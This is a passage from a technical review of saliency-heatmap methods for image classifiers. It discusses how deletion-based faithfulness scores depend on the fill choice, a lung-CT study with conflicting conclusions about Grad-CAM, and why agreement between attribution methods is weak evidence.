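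Results on a second dataset fit this explanation. For 256×256 photographs of industrial products, where the same ResNet would have an 8×8 grid, the deletion area was 0.413 for Grad-CAM and 0.886 for RISE. But the grid may not be the reason, because Jia and colleagues also started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, reduced the task to two classes and used a single training run.

The fill also mattered. When Jia and colleagues blurred the removed pixels of the wafer maps instead of setting them to zero, the area for attention rollout on ViT-Tiny rose from 0.221 to 0.693. Grad-CAM on the ResNet moved from third place to first, with an area of 0.559. Blurring may leave enough of a small cluster of defects for the network to recognise it. Zero seems the better choice for these maps because it already represents the background, but Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it can create wafer patterns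 unlike any in the training data. They conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a particular combination of network, method and fill, which seems right.

### Convolutional networks and transformers on lung scans

*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compared Grad-CAM on four convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It used 1,190 CT slices from 110 patients, labelled normal, benign or malignant, and kept a fifth of the slices for testing. The transformer was the most accurate, at 89%, against 83% to 88% for the convolutional networks.

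The paper defines three measures for the heatmaps, but gives results for none of them: overlap with the tumour, the fall in confidence when the highlighted area is masked, and consistency between training runs. Its conclusions about Grad-CAM, which come from looking at ten example slices, conflict. According to the abstract, Grad-CAM becomes much less faithful on the transformer, but the discussion of the examples describes the transformer's heatmaps as the most precise.

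The examples can't show whether the heatmaps reflect what the network used, because precision here means that the heatmap marked the lesion. DenseNet-161's heatmaps often highlighted the edges of the scan, which Panboonyuen takes as a sign that the network relies on irrelevant features there. The network may do so, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted areas that the network didn't use. Masking the edges and rerunning the network would help to distinguish these explanations.

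### When heatmaps disagree

Different methods can also give different heatmaps for the same image and network. Somani and Prasad compared nine methods on one fixed ResNet-50 in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a position paper for a 2025 workshop at the computer-vision conference ICCV. One of the methods, LIME, hides patches of similar pixels in many combinations and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. On PASCAL VOC, the regions highlighted by LIME and Grad-CAM often had an overlap (IoU) below 0.4.

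Some of this disagreement may reflect only the size of the highlighted regions. If one method highlights a tenth of the image and another highlights three-tenths, including that same tenth, their IoU is 0.33, even though they agree on the most important region.

Larger differences between two heatmaps don't show which one is wrong, and both may be right. One method may measure what each region contributed, and the other how strongly the output responds to a small change there. The methods may also use different references, or one may explain the raw score and the other the probability. Two heatmaps contradict each other only if they are meant to measure the same thing, and even then we need other evidence to choose between them.

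Somani and Prasad suggest that a region highlighted by several methods is likely to be meaningful, though they treat agreement as a sign of stability, not proof. They combine heatmaps by giving more weight to those that are concentrated and agree with the others. On PASCAL VOC, the combined heatmap's overlap with the object's outline was 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the best single method. But on a set of underwater photographs, the combined heatmap scored 0.55, compared with 0.74 for Grad-CAM++ alone. These figures measure plausibility, so they can't show that the consensus was more faithful.

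Agreement between methods is informative only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap at the last layer of a standard ResNet because their formulas are equivalent there, so their agreement adds no evidence. Methods with different formulas can also share an error. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment, seven of the eight methods assigned importance to the strip of the image that couldn't affect the network's output. Only HiResCAM correctly assigned it none, and a majority vote would have rejected that result.
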